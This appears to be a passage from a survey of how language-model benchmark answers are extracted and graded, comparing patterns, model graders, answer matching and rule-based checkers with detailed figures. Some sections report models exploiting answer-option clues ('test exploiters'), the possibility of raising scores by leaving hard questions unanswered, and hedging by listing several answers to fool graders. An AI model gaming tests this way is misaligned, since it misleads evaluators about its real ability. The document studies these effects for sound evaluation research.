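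The table gives the kappa between each method and the human readings, and in the last column the kappa among the humans themselves.

| Prompt | Patterns | Letter probabilities | xFinder, 8 billion | xFinder, 500 million | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.907 | 0.747 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 0.843 | none | 0.897 | 0.903 | 0.970 |
| Fixed answer format | 0.979 | 0.941 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
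| Worked examples | 0.973 | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 1.000 |

With a fixed format, pattern matching does almost as well as people. When the models reason first, its agreement falls from 0.979 to 0.843, and that of the larger xFinder model, which has the highest average, falls from 0.984 to 0.897. Agreement for people barely changes, so the outputs are mostly still readable. There is no agreement figure for letter probabilities with the reasoning prompt because that method can't take reasoning into account.

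Letter probabilities gave nearly the same accuracy as xFinder despite their low agreement of 0.747, probably because false acceptances and false rejections cancel in the average. The errors still matter to anyone who wants to know which questions a model got right.

The method used to read the answer can also change whether reasoning appears to help a model. With pattern matching, Mistral-7B scored 55.2 percent on the plain question and 53.0 percent when it reasoned first, so reasoning appeared to hurt. With xFinder, the same outputs scored 57.1 and 58.0 percent, a small benefit. Pattern matching also lowers some models' scores far more than others. Llama-2-7B's reasoned answers scored 37.7 percent with pattern matching and 43.7 percent with xFinder, while the two methods differed by only 0.6 points for Phi-4-mini.

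A fixed format with no room for reasoning would avoid most of these errors, but it lowers accuracy. Molfese and colleagues found that the eight models scored 1.7 points lower on average with the fixed format than with the plain question, and 2.5 points lower in science and mathematics. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found a much greater loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their models averaged 73.6 percent when they could reason before giving a marked final answer, but 43.1 percent when they had to write only the final answer. Asking for reasoning first and a marked answer at the end is a sensible compromise, but the reasoning prompt in the table already used that format, so the instruction alone does not solve the problem.

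### Outputs that contradict themselves

Models more often fail to give a single clear choice when they reason first. Molfese and colleagues had people read 250 reasoned outputs and 250 fixed-format outputs. There was no valid answer in 29 of the reasoned outputs, compared with 5 of the fixed-format outputs. Of the 29, 11 contained conflicting answers and 10 had reached the 512-token limit. Most of the others were irrelevant to the question or named an option that didn't exist.

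One model output contradicts itself. The question is on which continent most Venus figurines (prehistoric statuettes) have been found, with Europe as option A and Africa as option B. The output explains that most of them come from Europe but ends with "Answer: B. Africa". The 18 patterns return B because they match a letter after "Answer:". xFinder also failed to detect the contradiction. The human annotators recorded no valid answer, since the analysis supports A and the last line names B.

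The misreading doesn't change the score here, because the key is A and the model gets no point either way. But if a model argued for Africa and ended with "Answer: A", a grader that reads the last line would give it the point, although it would get no point under the annotators' rule.

A second kind of output gives several options as correct. One question gives the function f(x) = x³ + 2x² − 9x − 18 and asks which of four statements about it is true. The model goes through the options one at a time and labels each one the correct answer. xFinder returned A, which is right because the function factors into (x + 2)(x − 3)(x + 3) and so has three real roots, which is option A. The model therefore got credit, but its output would have included the correct option whatever the answer key was. A rule that took the last match would have returned D and marked the answer wrong, which would have been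 no better justified.

To measure how often extractors detect such problems, Molfese and colleagues built a test set of 1,000 outputs with contradictory reasoning and 1,000 with multiple answers. They made the contradictory outputs by using Gemini 1.5 Flash to replace the stated answer in ordinary outputs while leaving the reasoning unchanged. In one, the stated answer is that the right amount of toothpaste is a smear, but the reasoning is that dentists recommend a pea-sized amount. For the multiple-answer outputs, the same model wrote justifications for several options. People checked all the results. The larger xFinder model labelled only 1.9 percent of the contradictory outputs and 10.9 percent of the multiple-answer outputs as invalid, and the smaller one labelled less than 1 percent of each as invalid.

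These figures show a weakness, but they may overstate its practical importance. An extractor that returns "a smear" has correctly reported the stated answer, which is what some evaluators would want. Conflicting answers were also fairly rare in the real outputs, occurring in 11 of 250 with reasoning and 23 of 1,000 overall. Even if an extractor missed all of them, the score on the outputs with reasoning would change by at most 4.4 points, and by less if some of the stated answers were wrong anyway.

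An extractor may also make a more worrying error and solve the question itself. Molfese and colleagues tested this with texts that contained no choice. One listed the options and included a statement that the correct one was easy to identify, without naming it. On MMLU-Redux, the larger xFinder model returned a letter for 58.9 percent of these texts, and 68.2 percent of those letters matched the key. Guessing among four options would match about 25 percent of the time, so the extractor must have used its own knowledge. The smaller model returned a letter for 45.7 percent of the texts, but only 29.3 percent of those letters matched, which is little better than guessing.

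An extractor that knows the subject can earn a model points for an answer the model never gave. Without a safeguard, a more capable extractor could do this more often on hard questions, and weak models would gain the most because they leave more outputs unfinished.

### Extraction failures in newer models

The models in that comparison are small and old by current standards. Later evidence suggests that capable models usually follow a clear format. *Macaron* reports almost no extraction errors for the models that had to end their answers with a structured line. The remaining problems occur mostly in particular models and set-ups, and some are large.

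Nowak and colleagues ran 13 open-weight models on MMLU-Pro and extracted the answers with patterns adapted from the standard ones. For most models, the main pattern matched more than 95 percent of outputs. For two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, it matched only 73 and 84 percent, mostly because these models left out spaces in their answers. The program used the last sentence instead for 17 and 10 percent of their outputs.

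Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked 36 models to finish with "Final answer:" and a letter. They compared the results of pattern matching with labels from a larger model, which had agreed with human annotators on 97.5 percent of a sample. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, pattern matching lowered the measured accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places, while Llama-3 70B lost 1.1 points. Outputs in which the pattern found nothing accounted for only half a point of Qwen's loss. The rest came from answers that the program found but failed to match to the key. The pattern captures everything after "Final answer:", so an answer written as "B) It is 4 percent lower" may fail an exact comparison with "B".

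This result shows a weakness in the popular approach of trying patterns first and using a model only when they find nothing, as *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) does. This saves money, but it can't correct a wrong match. On the coat output, the pattern finds A, so the text is never passed to the model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried the same approach with their own trained grader as the model. It raised the share of correct verdicts on multiple-choice questions from 88.8 to only 90.5 percent, whereas using the trained grader on every output gave 97.7 percent.

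Difficult questions also produce more unreadable outputs. For OLMo-3 32B, the pattern found nothing in 0.3 percent of outputs on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but in 51.1 percent on the graduate-level GPQA. The team stopped all outputs at 2,048 tokens, so the model was probably still working when it reached the limit. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. With a limit of 256 tokens, two-thirds of the responses from Qwen3-8B ended in the middle of its reasoning, so the team had to switch the reasoning off and generate them again.

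Reading errors might contribute to a research finding. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found that small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, and attributed this to the large models' long-winded answers. Asking the large models to be brief raised their accuracy on these problems by 26 points. But brief answers are also easier to read, and Hakim's program marked any output without a clear answer as wrong. Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5 percent correctly. That rate may not hold for the 115 problems, because misread answers from large models would collect among the problems that large models seem to fail, just as wrong keys do. Most of the long answers were well under the 512-token limit and so were not cut off, which suggests the effect may be largely real. Checking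 the large models' answers to those 115 problems by hand would show how much of the effect is real.

### When exact matching beats a model grader

Yeom and colleagues first had a 14-billion-parameter model judge whether each whole response was correct, instead of searching it for an option letter, but they later decided against this method. They were testing ten open-weight models on MMLU questions in six languages. On a sample that people also graded, the model grader passed 66.0 percent of the multiple-choice responses, while the human reviewers passed 37.9 percent. The model grader accepted 55 responses in which the reviewer had marked the selected option wrong, even though it had been given the reference answer.

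The team went back to extracting the letter and comparing it with the key. The extracted letter matched the reviewers' reading of the option on 98.1 percent of responses. The resulting grade matched their overall verdict less often, on 85.6 percent, mainly because the reviewers also failed responses that gave a bad justification for the right option. The choice of grader greatly changed the measured gap between languages, with the models scoring 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones under exact matching but only 3.8 points higher under the model grader.

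This was an unusually easy case for exact matching because the prompt told the models to begin with the letter and then justify it. The program failed to extract a letter from only 1.5 percent of the 345,600 responses. The team settled its extraction rules after the human grading, so the 98.1 percent figure may be slightly too high. Also, a model that has to give the letter first can't use its written justification to work out the answer.

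Nowak and colleagues replaced the option letters with dashes, had the model repeat the text of its choice, and used a small language model to find the option closest in meaning. This prevents a model from choosing the right text but giving the wrong letter. It also makes it harder for a model to score well by copying the answer's position from the worked examples. On questions made of random words, some models scored above 95 percent with lettered options when the "correct" answer was in the same position in the examples and the test question. With dashes and full text, several models fell to around 25 percent, the rate for guessing. On real benchmarks, average accuracy dropped only slightly.

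### Making the extractor quote its source

Requiring an extractor to quote the response can prevent it from inventing answers. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes such a system for a benchmark in which models locate and measure structures in medical images. The extractor receives the response but neither the image nor the correct value, and it doesn't grade the answer. It has to quote the sentence that contains the answer. An ordinary program then looks for the quotation in the original response and takes the numbers from the quotation, ignoring any that the extractor reports separately, so a number that the answering model never wrote can't get into the results.

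The gains were large because the benchmark's original rule accepted only answers inside a particular pair of tags. Across 18 models, that rule had rejected 23.0 percent of the responses on tumour measurement and 26.2 percent of those on angles and distances. With the extractor, the share of tumour responses with a readable answer rose from 77.0 to 89.7 percent. For Llama-3.2-11B it rose from 14.5 to 97.9 percent, so nearly all of that model's apparent failures to answer were formatting problems. These figures measure how often the program could find an answer, and many of the recovered measurements may still be inaccurate.

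MedVision's questions have numerical answers, but the same check would work with options. For the coat output, the extractor would quote "so I choose B", and the program would find those words and record B. If a text contained only a statement that the right option is easy to identify, the extractor would find no choice to quote. However, the check would still accept an option quoted from a list that the model had merely repeated. It would also accept "Answer: B. Africa" from the Venus output, because those words appear there, even though the output contradicts itself. To catch the contradiction, a grader would have to check separately whether the rest of the response supports the quoted answer.

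### Wrong, excluded or asked again

Evaluators still have to decide how to handle outputs they can't read. Yeom and colleagues count them as wrong, as does Hakim. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), which compares repeated answers from the same model, excludes them. The choice can determine which of two models scores higher. Suppose Model X and Model Y each answer 1,000 four-option questions. Model X gives 760 correct answers and 50 unreadable ones, while Model Y gives 780 correct answers and no unreadable ones. Model X scores 76% if unreadable answers count as wrong and 80% if they are excluded, while Model Y scores 78% under either rule.

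| Treatment of the 50 outputs | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 760 / 1,000 = 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Exclude them | 760 / 950 = 80.0% | 78.0% |
| Pick an option at random | about 772.5 / 1,000 = 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Ask again: 25 become readable, 15 of them correct | 775 / 1,000 = 77.5% | 78.0% |

Excluding unreadable outputs puts Model X ahead, but it assumes that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the rest. That is doubtful if unreadable answers are more common on hard questions, as they were for OLMo-3. A model could then raise its score by failing to answer hard questions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* excludes invalid outputs from accuracy but reports the share of valid outputs beside it, so readers can see when a high score comes from a model that often gives no usable answer.

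If a model doesn't choose an option, repeating the prompt is unlikely to help when the model has a stable reason for not answering or the length limit is too low. If a retry works, the model has had a second attempt that other models didn't get, so an evaluator should report how many answers came from retries.

How to score an unreadable output depends on why it was unreadable. If the model refused, endorsed several options or ran out of space under a reasonable limit, it didn't answer the question, and it is fair to count the item as wrong. If it gave a clear answer in an unexpected format, the grader failed, and someone should read the output again. MedVision records "no answer stated" separately from "undetermined", its label for responses that neither the rule nor the extractor could process. Undetermined responses made up about 0.4 percent of the total.

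Publishing the number of unreadable outputs takes almost no effort and lets readers apply their own rule. If Model X scores 76.0 percent on 1,000 outputs, with 50 unreadable ones counted as wrong, readers can work out that its score would be 80.0 percent with those 50 excluded and at most 81.0 percent if all 50 had been correct.

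## How an answer is compared with a reference answer

A multiple-choice item is easy to mark once the grader has identified the chosen option, because the grader only has to check whether two letters match. But a model can use the options as clues, and they often reveal more than the benchmark's makers intended. Some evaluators therefore remove the options and let the model answer in its own words. The grader then has to decide whether the model's text or formula expresses the same answer as the reference.

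### Picking the right option without the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much the options reveal by themselves. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the keyed answer from the options with the question removed, and then tested it on items it had not seen. These are some of the results, in percent:

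| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50 | 83 |

The questions in MMMU-Pro are about images, and the model saw neither the image nor the question.

Some of the clues are simple. In one MMLU-Pro item about a change in entropy, nine of the ten options end in "J/K", and the keyed answer is "0" with no unit. In another, about bacterial cells, the keyed answer lists six cell components and every other option lists three. Attempts to remove such clues have sometimes failed. The trained model scored 93 percent from the options alone on GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of the older benchmark HellaSwag, compared with 87 percent on the original.

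These figures show what a model could gain from the options if it had learned to look for clues. A model that hasn't learned this gains less. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, looked at what models do in an ordinary test, where they see both the question and the options. They gave 15 benchmarks to 27 models, with and without options, and measured how much the options helped beyond lucky guessing. Let A_FT be a model's accuracy when it answers freely, A_MC its accuracy when it sees k options, and suppose it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. Its multiple-choice accuracy should then be A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k, and the excess is

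E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

A model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly without seeing any options should score 70 percent when given four options, because guessing at random on the remaining 40 percent adds 10 points. If it scores 80 percent, E is 10 points, the difference between its actual and expected scores.

Large reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, tended to do much better when shown the options than the formula predicts. When models reasoned first and saw the options only afterwards, multiple-choice accuracy remained a good guide to their accuracy without options. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably reduce the extra accuracy. A later version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made.

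E depends on how the free answers were graded, and Raman and colleagues used a rule-based program. If that program rejects a tenth of the correct free answers, the model in the example appears to have a free accuracy of 54 percent instead of 60, and E comes out 4.5 points too high. They limited this problem by keeping only questions whose keyed answer the program could process. In a test that didn't depend on the program, they replaced one option in each item with "No other option is correct", which was the right answer in one item out of k. This change makes elimination less dependable, and it narrowed the gap between reasoning models and other models.

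### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose a different test, which they call answer matching. The answering model receives only the question and writes a free-form answer. A second model receives the question, that answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers match. The model grader for Humanity's Last Exam works in much the same way.

Comparing a response with a reference answer is usually easier than judging it without one. A grader with no reference has to decide whether the response is correct, which can be as hard as solving the problem. A grader with a reference only has to decide whether the two are equivalent as answers to the question. This advantage disappears when a question has many correct answers that aren't equivalent to each other. For example, if the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, checking for a loop is simple, but comparing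 the response with one reference network is difficult and would reject most correct answers.

The team first tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems with short mathematical answers. A rule-based program can grade these answers reliably enough to serve as the standard, and the problems also have a multiple-choice version. The team measured agreement with Scott's pi, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa but uses the average of the two graders' pass rates to calculate chance agreement. (For the earlier example of 100 answers, both are 0.66.) The answers came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

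| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Answering model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option, without seeing the list | 0.07 |

A grader with 1.7 billion parameters that saw the reference answer did far better than one with 671 billion that did not. The low figure for multiple choice has a different cause. The chosen letters were read correctly, but the model picked the right option for many problems that it could not solve without the options, and these made up 85 percent of the disagreements. Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50 percent, close to the correct 52 percent, but often credited the model for the wrong problems.

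For questions answered in ordinary language, human grades have to serve as the standard. Two members of the team graded responses from four models, 800 to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA. They worked independently, used web searches and calculators, and compared each response with the reference answer. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and whether it had only one right answer. The comparison used the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that met both conditions.

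On both benchmarks, recent large models given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Agreement was lower for models without the reference and lower still for multiple choice. This is good evidence that a model can compare two short answers as a person would. Because the graders shared the same reference answers, the test can't detect wrong ones. The question selection also removed vague questions and questions with several answers, where matching is most likely to go wrong.

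That selection limits how far the method can replace multiple choice. An automatic filter cut MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500 before the 800 were drawn, so perhaps three in ten of the original questions would pass both stages. Law, history and psychology lost the most. On the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions, models scored more than 20 points lower without answer options than with them. The best model reached 60 percent, and several models changed rank.

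Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models with both multiple choice and answer matching, and found that answer matching cost no more, even with a large grader. Models wrote longer responses when they were given options, often because they solved the problem first and then went through the options if their answer wasn't listed.

### How a rule-based checker works

The older way to grade free answers is with a rule-based checker, a program that contains no language model. It extracts the final answer from the response and normalises it, which means rewriting it in a standard form without spaces, currency signs or formatting commands. It then tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer.

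Suppose the coat question asked for the final price as a fraction of the original, with 0.96 as the reference answer. A checker that only compares strings would reject "24/25". A better checker treats both answers as mathematical expressions, subtracts one from the other and accepts the response if the difference simplifies to zero. Math-Verify, a widely used program, compares answers this way.

Numerical answers also need a rule for rounding. The checker of Raman and colleagues rounds the reference to the number of significant figures in the model's answer. If the reference is 2.8817, the answer 2.88 passes because the reference rounds to 2.88 at three significant figures. The answer 2.885 has more digits but fails because the reference rounds to 2.882 at four. The rule deliberately penalizes models for giving more precision than the calculation supports.

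Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle, and of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A programmer can add a rule for each case, but there will always be more. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) points out that some pairs can't have a fixed rule. For example, 1 + 3.14 is wrong if the question asks for the exact value 1 + π, but it may be acceptable in an applied problem that calls for a rounded value.

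A checking program's settings matter as much as the choice of program. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which reference answers were rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms and given to four configurations of popular checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures on forms that it was supposed to handle. A report that names only the program therefore omits settings that could change the score considerably.

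### What a model grader is told

A model grader's instructions act as its marking scheme. Chandak and colleagues instruct their grader to "ONLY check whether the given response matches the ground truth answer", where "ground truth" means the reference answer, and add that it does "NOT NEED to assess the correctness of the response." The grader gives its verdict as a 1 or a 0 between two tags so that a program can read it.

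Under their definition, a matching response "must have at least as much information as the ground-truth". It may be more specific than the reference ("Labrador" where the reference is "dog") but not less specific. The vague answer about a 4 percent change in the coat's price therefore also fails under this definition.

The prompt also lets a response contain additional correct answers. This is reasonable when a question has several, but it could let a model hedge by listing candidates. A grader told not to assess correctness would have difficulty detecting that the extra answers are wrong. Chandak and colleagues say they did not test whether models could exploit the grader with vague or multiple answers.

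For numbers, the prompt requires a relative error below 1 percent:

|response − reference| / mean(response, reference) < 0.01

A relative tolerance of 1 percent suits a measured length better than a date. If the reference is 1945, the answer 1950 has a relative error of about 0.26 percent and is within the tolerance. A sensible grader would probably reject it anyway, but would then be relying on judgment instead of the written rule. Whole-number answers have the same problem, since 1,001 is within 1 percent of 1,000. A benchmark that mixes dates, counts and measurements needs a separate tolerance for each.

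### Rules reject too much and models accept too much

Studies of graders usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, so the false rejection rate is 1 minus recall.

Huang and colleagues built a test set of 8,000 responses to mathematics problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93). They then ran three popular rule-based checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model. All three had a precision above 99 percent, but their recall was much lower, falling to 78 percent on the hardest dataset. Recall also fell as the answering models improved, apparently because stronger models solve problems whose answers have more complicated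 forms.

Across the study's tests, Gupta and Joshi report an average recall of 86 to 93 percent in mathematics and 35 to 58 percent in general science, where answers more often contain words and units. Math-Verify had a recall of 47 percent on the science set. If it accepted no wrong answers there, a model that answered 70 percent of the questions correctly would score about 33 percent.

Model graders tend to err the other way. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker and a model grader marked answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule falsely rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model falsely accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and also rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. Applied to 1,000 answers of which 700 are correct, these rates give the following results:

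| | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong verdicts | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 73 | 0 | 73 | 62.7% |
| Model grader | 113 | 101 | 214 | 68.7% |

The model grader makes nearly three times as many mistakes, but its score is closer to the true 70 percent because its two kinds of error almost cancel out.

That model grader was unusually poor by current standards. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 1,000 questions from 41 sources, with one correct and one incorrect response to each question. At least two people labelled every response, and a third settled disagreements. All the graders had the reference answer. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for each type of answer, and the last column shows the result on a second, harder set.

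| Grader | Numbers | Formulas | Options | Text | All | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.2 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 94.2 | 89.8 | 96.8 | 89.4 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 95.9 | 87.9 |

Half the responses in the main set are correct, so a grader that rejects everything has 50 percent accuracy. If Math-Verify accepts almost no wrong answers here either, its 85.6 percent accuracy on numbers means it recognises about 71 percent of the correct ones, and on text it recognises about 3 percent. It was built for mathematics, so the text result mostly shows how it performs outside its intended use. The best model graders are wrong about 4 percent of the time overall, far less often than the grader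 in the MATH-500 study. Qwen3-1.7B agreed almost perfectly with the standard on MATH but gave a wrong verdict on nearly one in five of these more varied responses, so small graders deserve more caution than the MATH result suggests.

Scores on the hard set need to be read differently. Yan and colleagues chose its 1,000 responses from about 1.45 million, using those on which five model graders split three to two. Two or three of the five were therefore right about each response, so their average accuracy on the set must fall between about 40 and 60 percent, however good they are in general. A grader that rejected every response would get 70.9 percent, because 709 of the responses are wrong. Math-Verify, at 76.0, is only slightly better than that, although it appears to beat GPT-4o. Yan and colleagues infer from the large share of wrong responses that larger models are more likely to accept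 incorrect answers. This fits the general pattern, but the evidence is indirect because the set includes only responses that divided the five graders.

There are exceptions in both directions. One rule-based checker that Gupta and Joshi describe accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, presumably because its numerical tolerance was too wide. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics answers, accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong responses but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. The wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. Some model graders also accept answers with no content.

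### Using rules first and a model second

Rule-based checkers are nearly always right when they accept a mathematical answer, so an evaluator can keep those acceptances and send only the rejected answers to a model. This is safer than the similar arrangement for extracting the chosen option from a multiple-choice response, where a pattern could return the wrong letter without any sign of error.

Huang and colleagues tested such a combination, which raised recall by about 3 points over the rule alone and kept precision above 98 percent. The gain depends on the model, because the answers the rule rejects are the difficult ones. Qwen2.5-7B recovered about half of the correct answers among them, and 16 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters and special training for this task, recovered 86 percent, and 10 percent of the answers it accepted were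 wrong.

AutoVerifier develops the idea further by letting each rule return "abstain" as well as "correct" or "incorrect". A model decides only when every rule abstains. Zhao and colleagues collected the errors of an existing model grader on 5,000 examples and grouped them into recurring types. When a fixed procedure could settle a type of error, they wrote the procedure as code, which they added only if it caused no new errors when rerun on the examples. For types that needed judgment, they wrote extra instructions for the model. People can read and edit the code, which they can't do with rules that a model has learned in training.

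The finished system's verdicts were right 93.05 percent of the time, averaged over four test sets. The same model was right 91.03 percent of the time with the standard instructions and 91.29 percent with the improved instructions but no code, so most of the gain came from the code. The rules also eliminated about a third of the calls to the model. The closest competitor, CoSineVerifier, had results on only three of the four sets. On those three, the finished system averaged 93.03 percent and CoSineVerifier 92.73 percent, a lead of 0.3 points, though Zhao and colleagues describe a large margin over earlier graders.

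### References that contradict the grader's knowledge

All these methods assume that the grader uses the reference it receives. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions from four factual benchmarks by replacing the correct references with false ones. Each question had two candidate answers, one that matched the original reference and one that matched the false one. A grader that follows its instructions should accept the candidate that matches the reference it was given and reject the other. The 13 graders used OpenAI's widely adopted instructions for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

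In the harsher version, the false reference came from another question with the same type of answer in the same benchmark. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, for example, the reference changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, so a response that names Bing Russell should pass.

The table shows the results for SciQ, a set of school science questions, where the effect was strongest. The first two columns give the percentage of correct verdicts with each kind of reference. The last two columns split the results for false references by candidate.

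| Grader | True reference | False reference | Accepts the matching answer | Rejects the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5 | 57.2 | 18.2 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
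| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |

The last two columns show that graders with similar totals can fail in opposite ways. When the reference was false, GPT-4o rejected nearly everything. It rejected true answers because they didn't match the reference, and matching answers apparently because they were false. The small Qwen3 reasoning model accepted nearly everything, including 76 percent of the true answers that contradicted the reference. Qwen2.5-72B came closest to ignoring the reference and grading from its own knowledge.

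Lee and colleagues traced the failures to this conflict with a further test. When a grader answered a question incorrectly, they used its wrong answer as the reference. The gap between true and false references then almost vanished, so the graders could follow the instructions when the reference agreed with what they had learned. The gap was also small for facts that change quickly, which models learn less firmly.

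They conclude that greater model capacity does not remove the problem, but their figures support this only for models without special reasoning training. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy with false references fell from 57.2 percent for the smallest model to 45.7 for the middle one and 35.1 for the largest. Among reasoning models, the larger Qwen3 model beat the smaller one by 27 points on SciQ and by 2 to 8 points on the other three benchmarks. GPT-5, the most capable grader in the experiment, had largely overcome the problem, losing only 2.3 points on SciQ and less than 3 on every benchmark. These three reasoning models are too few to establish a general trend.

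Asking an ordinary model to reason did not have the same effect. When GPT-4o had to write out its reasoning first, its loss on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. In the Mowgli case, a grader wrote in its reasoning that the reference was incorrect and concluded that the matching answer was incorrect too. A stronger instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points, which is still large.

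Such absurd references are rare in real answer keys, so these losses overstate the practical risk. Lee and colleagues also tested false references that sound plausible and are closer to ordinary mistakes in a key, such as the claim that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. With these references, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on SciQ and 8 to 13 points on the other benchmarks, while GPT-5 lost 1.3 points at most. Mistakes in the key are therefore a much greater concern for evaluators who still use an older grader than for those who use a recent reasoning model.

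### When a grader should overrule the key

A grader whose job is to compare answers should follow the reference even when the reference is false. Otherwise the score no longer measures agreement with the published key, and two laboratories with different graders will in effect use different keys. Some benchmarks also have reference answers that deliberately contradict common knowledge, for example to test whether a model can reason from an invented premise. In others the key is more up to date than the grader, so a grader trained before an election may treat the new president's name as an error.

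Still, a fair number of reference answers are wrong, and a grader that rejects one of them may be giving the verdict a well-informed person would give. Whether overruling reference answers improves the results depends on how accurate the grader is compared with them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong and the grader answers 90 percent of the questions correctly, whether or not the reference is right. If the grader always uses its own answer instead, it corrects 45 wrong references and replaces 95 right ones with errors. At 98 percent, it corrects 49 and introduces 19 errors. At 50 percent, which is more realistic for a very hard benchmark, it corrects 25 and introduces 475.

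Even a grader that is right 98 percent of the time should not overrule the key silently. Its mistakes are likely to favour answering models that make the same mistakes, and nobody can see from the score which verdicts followed the key. An evaluator can avoid this by asking the grader separately whether the response matches the reference and whether the reference itself looks wrong. Only the first judgement counts towards the score. A person reviews each reference that the grader flags as wrong and, if they agree, the evaluator changes the key for every model and regrades all the responses to that item.

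## Grading without a reference answer, and errors that model graders share

A grader without a reference answer has to work out for itself whether a response is right. This happens when evaluators have no answer key, or when developers have a model attempt a new problem many times and want to keep only the good attempts.

### Solving the item in order to grade it

Suppose a grader works out its own answer to each item and accepts a response only if the two match. Let g be the share of items the grader answers correctly. Let m be the chance that the grader and the answering model give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the grader's success on an item is unrelated to the answering model's, then

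false rejection rate = 1 − g

false acceptance rate = (1 − g) × m

A grader that solves 80 percent of the items rejects 20 percent of the correct responses. If m is 0.5, it also accepts 10 percent of the wrong ones. On the coat item, a grader that assumes equal percentages cancel out will answer A, reject the correct answer B, and accept A from any model that makes the same mistake. In practice, both models tend to get the same hard items wrong, so the formula overstates false rejections and understates false acceptances.

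A grader doesn't always have to solve the item to grade an answer. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. A grader may also notice a false step without knowing the right answer. But it may skip these checks and accept an answer because it reads well.

### Having the grader answer first

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found that graders lean towards accepting answers. They had 11 models grade answers from three mostly smaller models on 21 tasks, without reference answers. On MMLU-Pro, every grader passed more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points.

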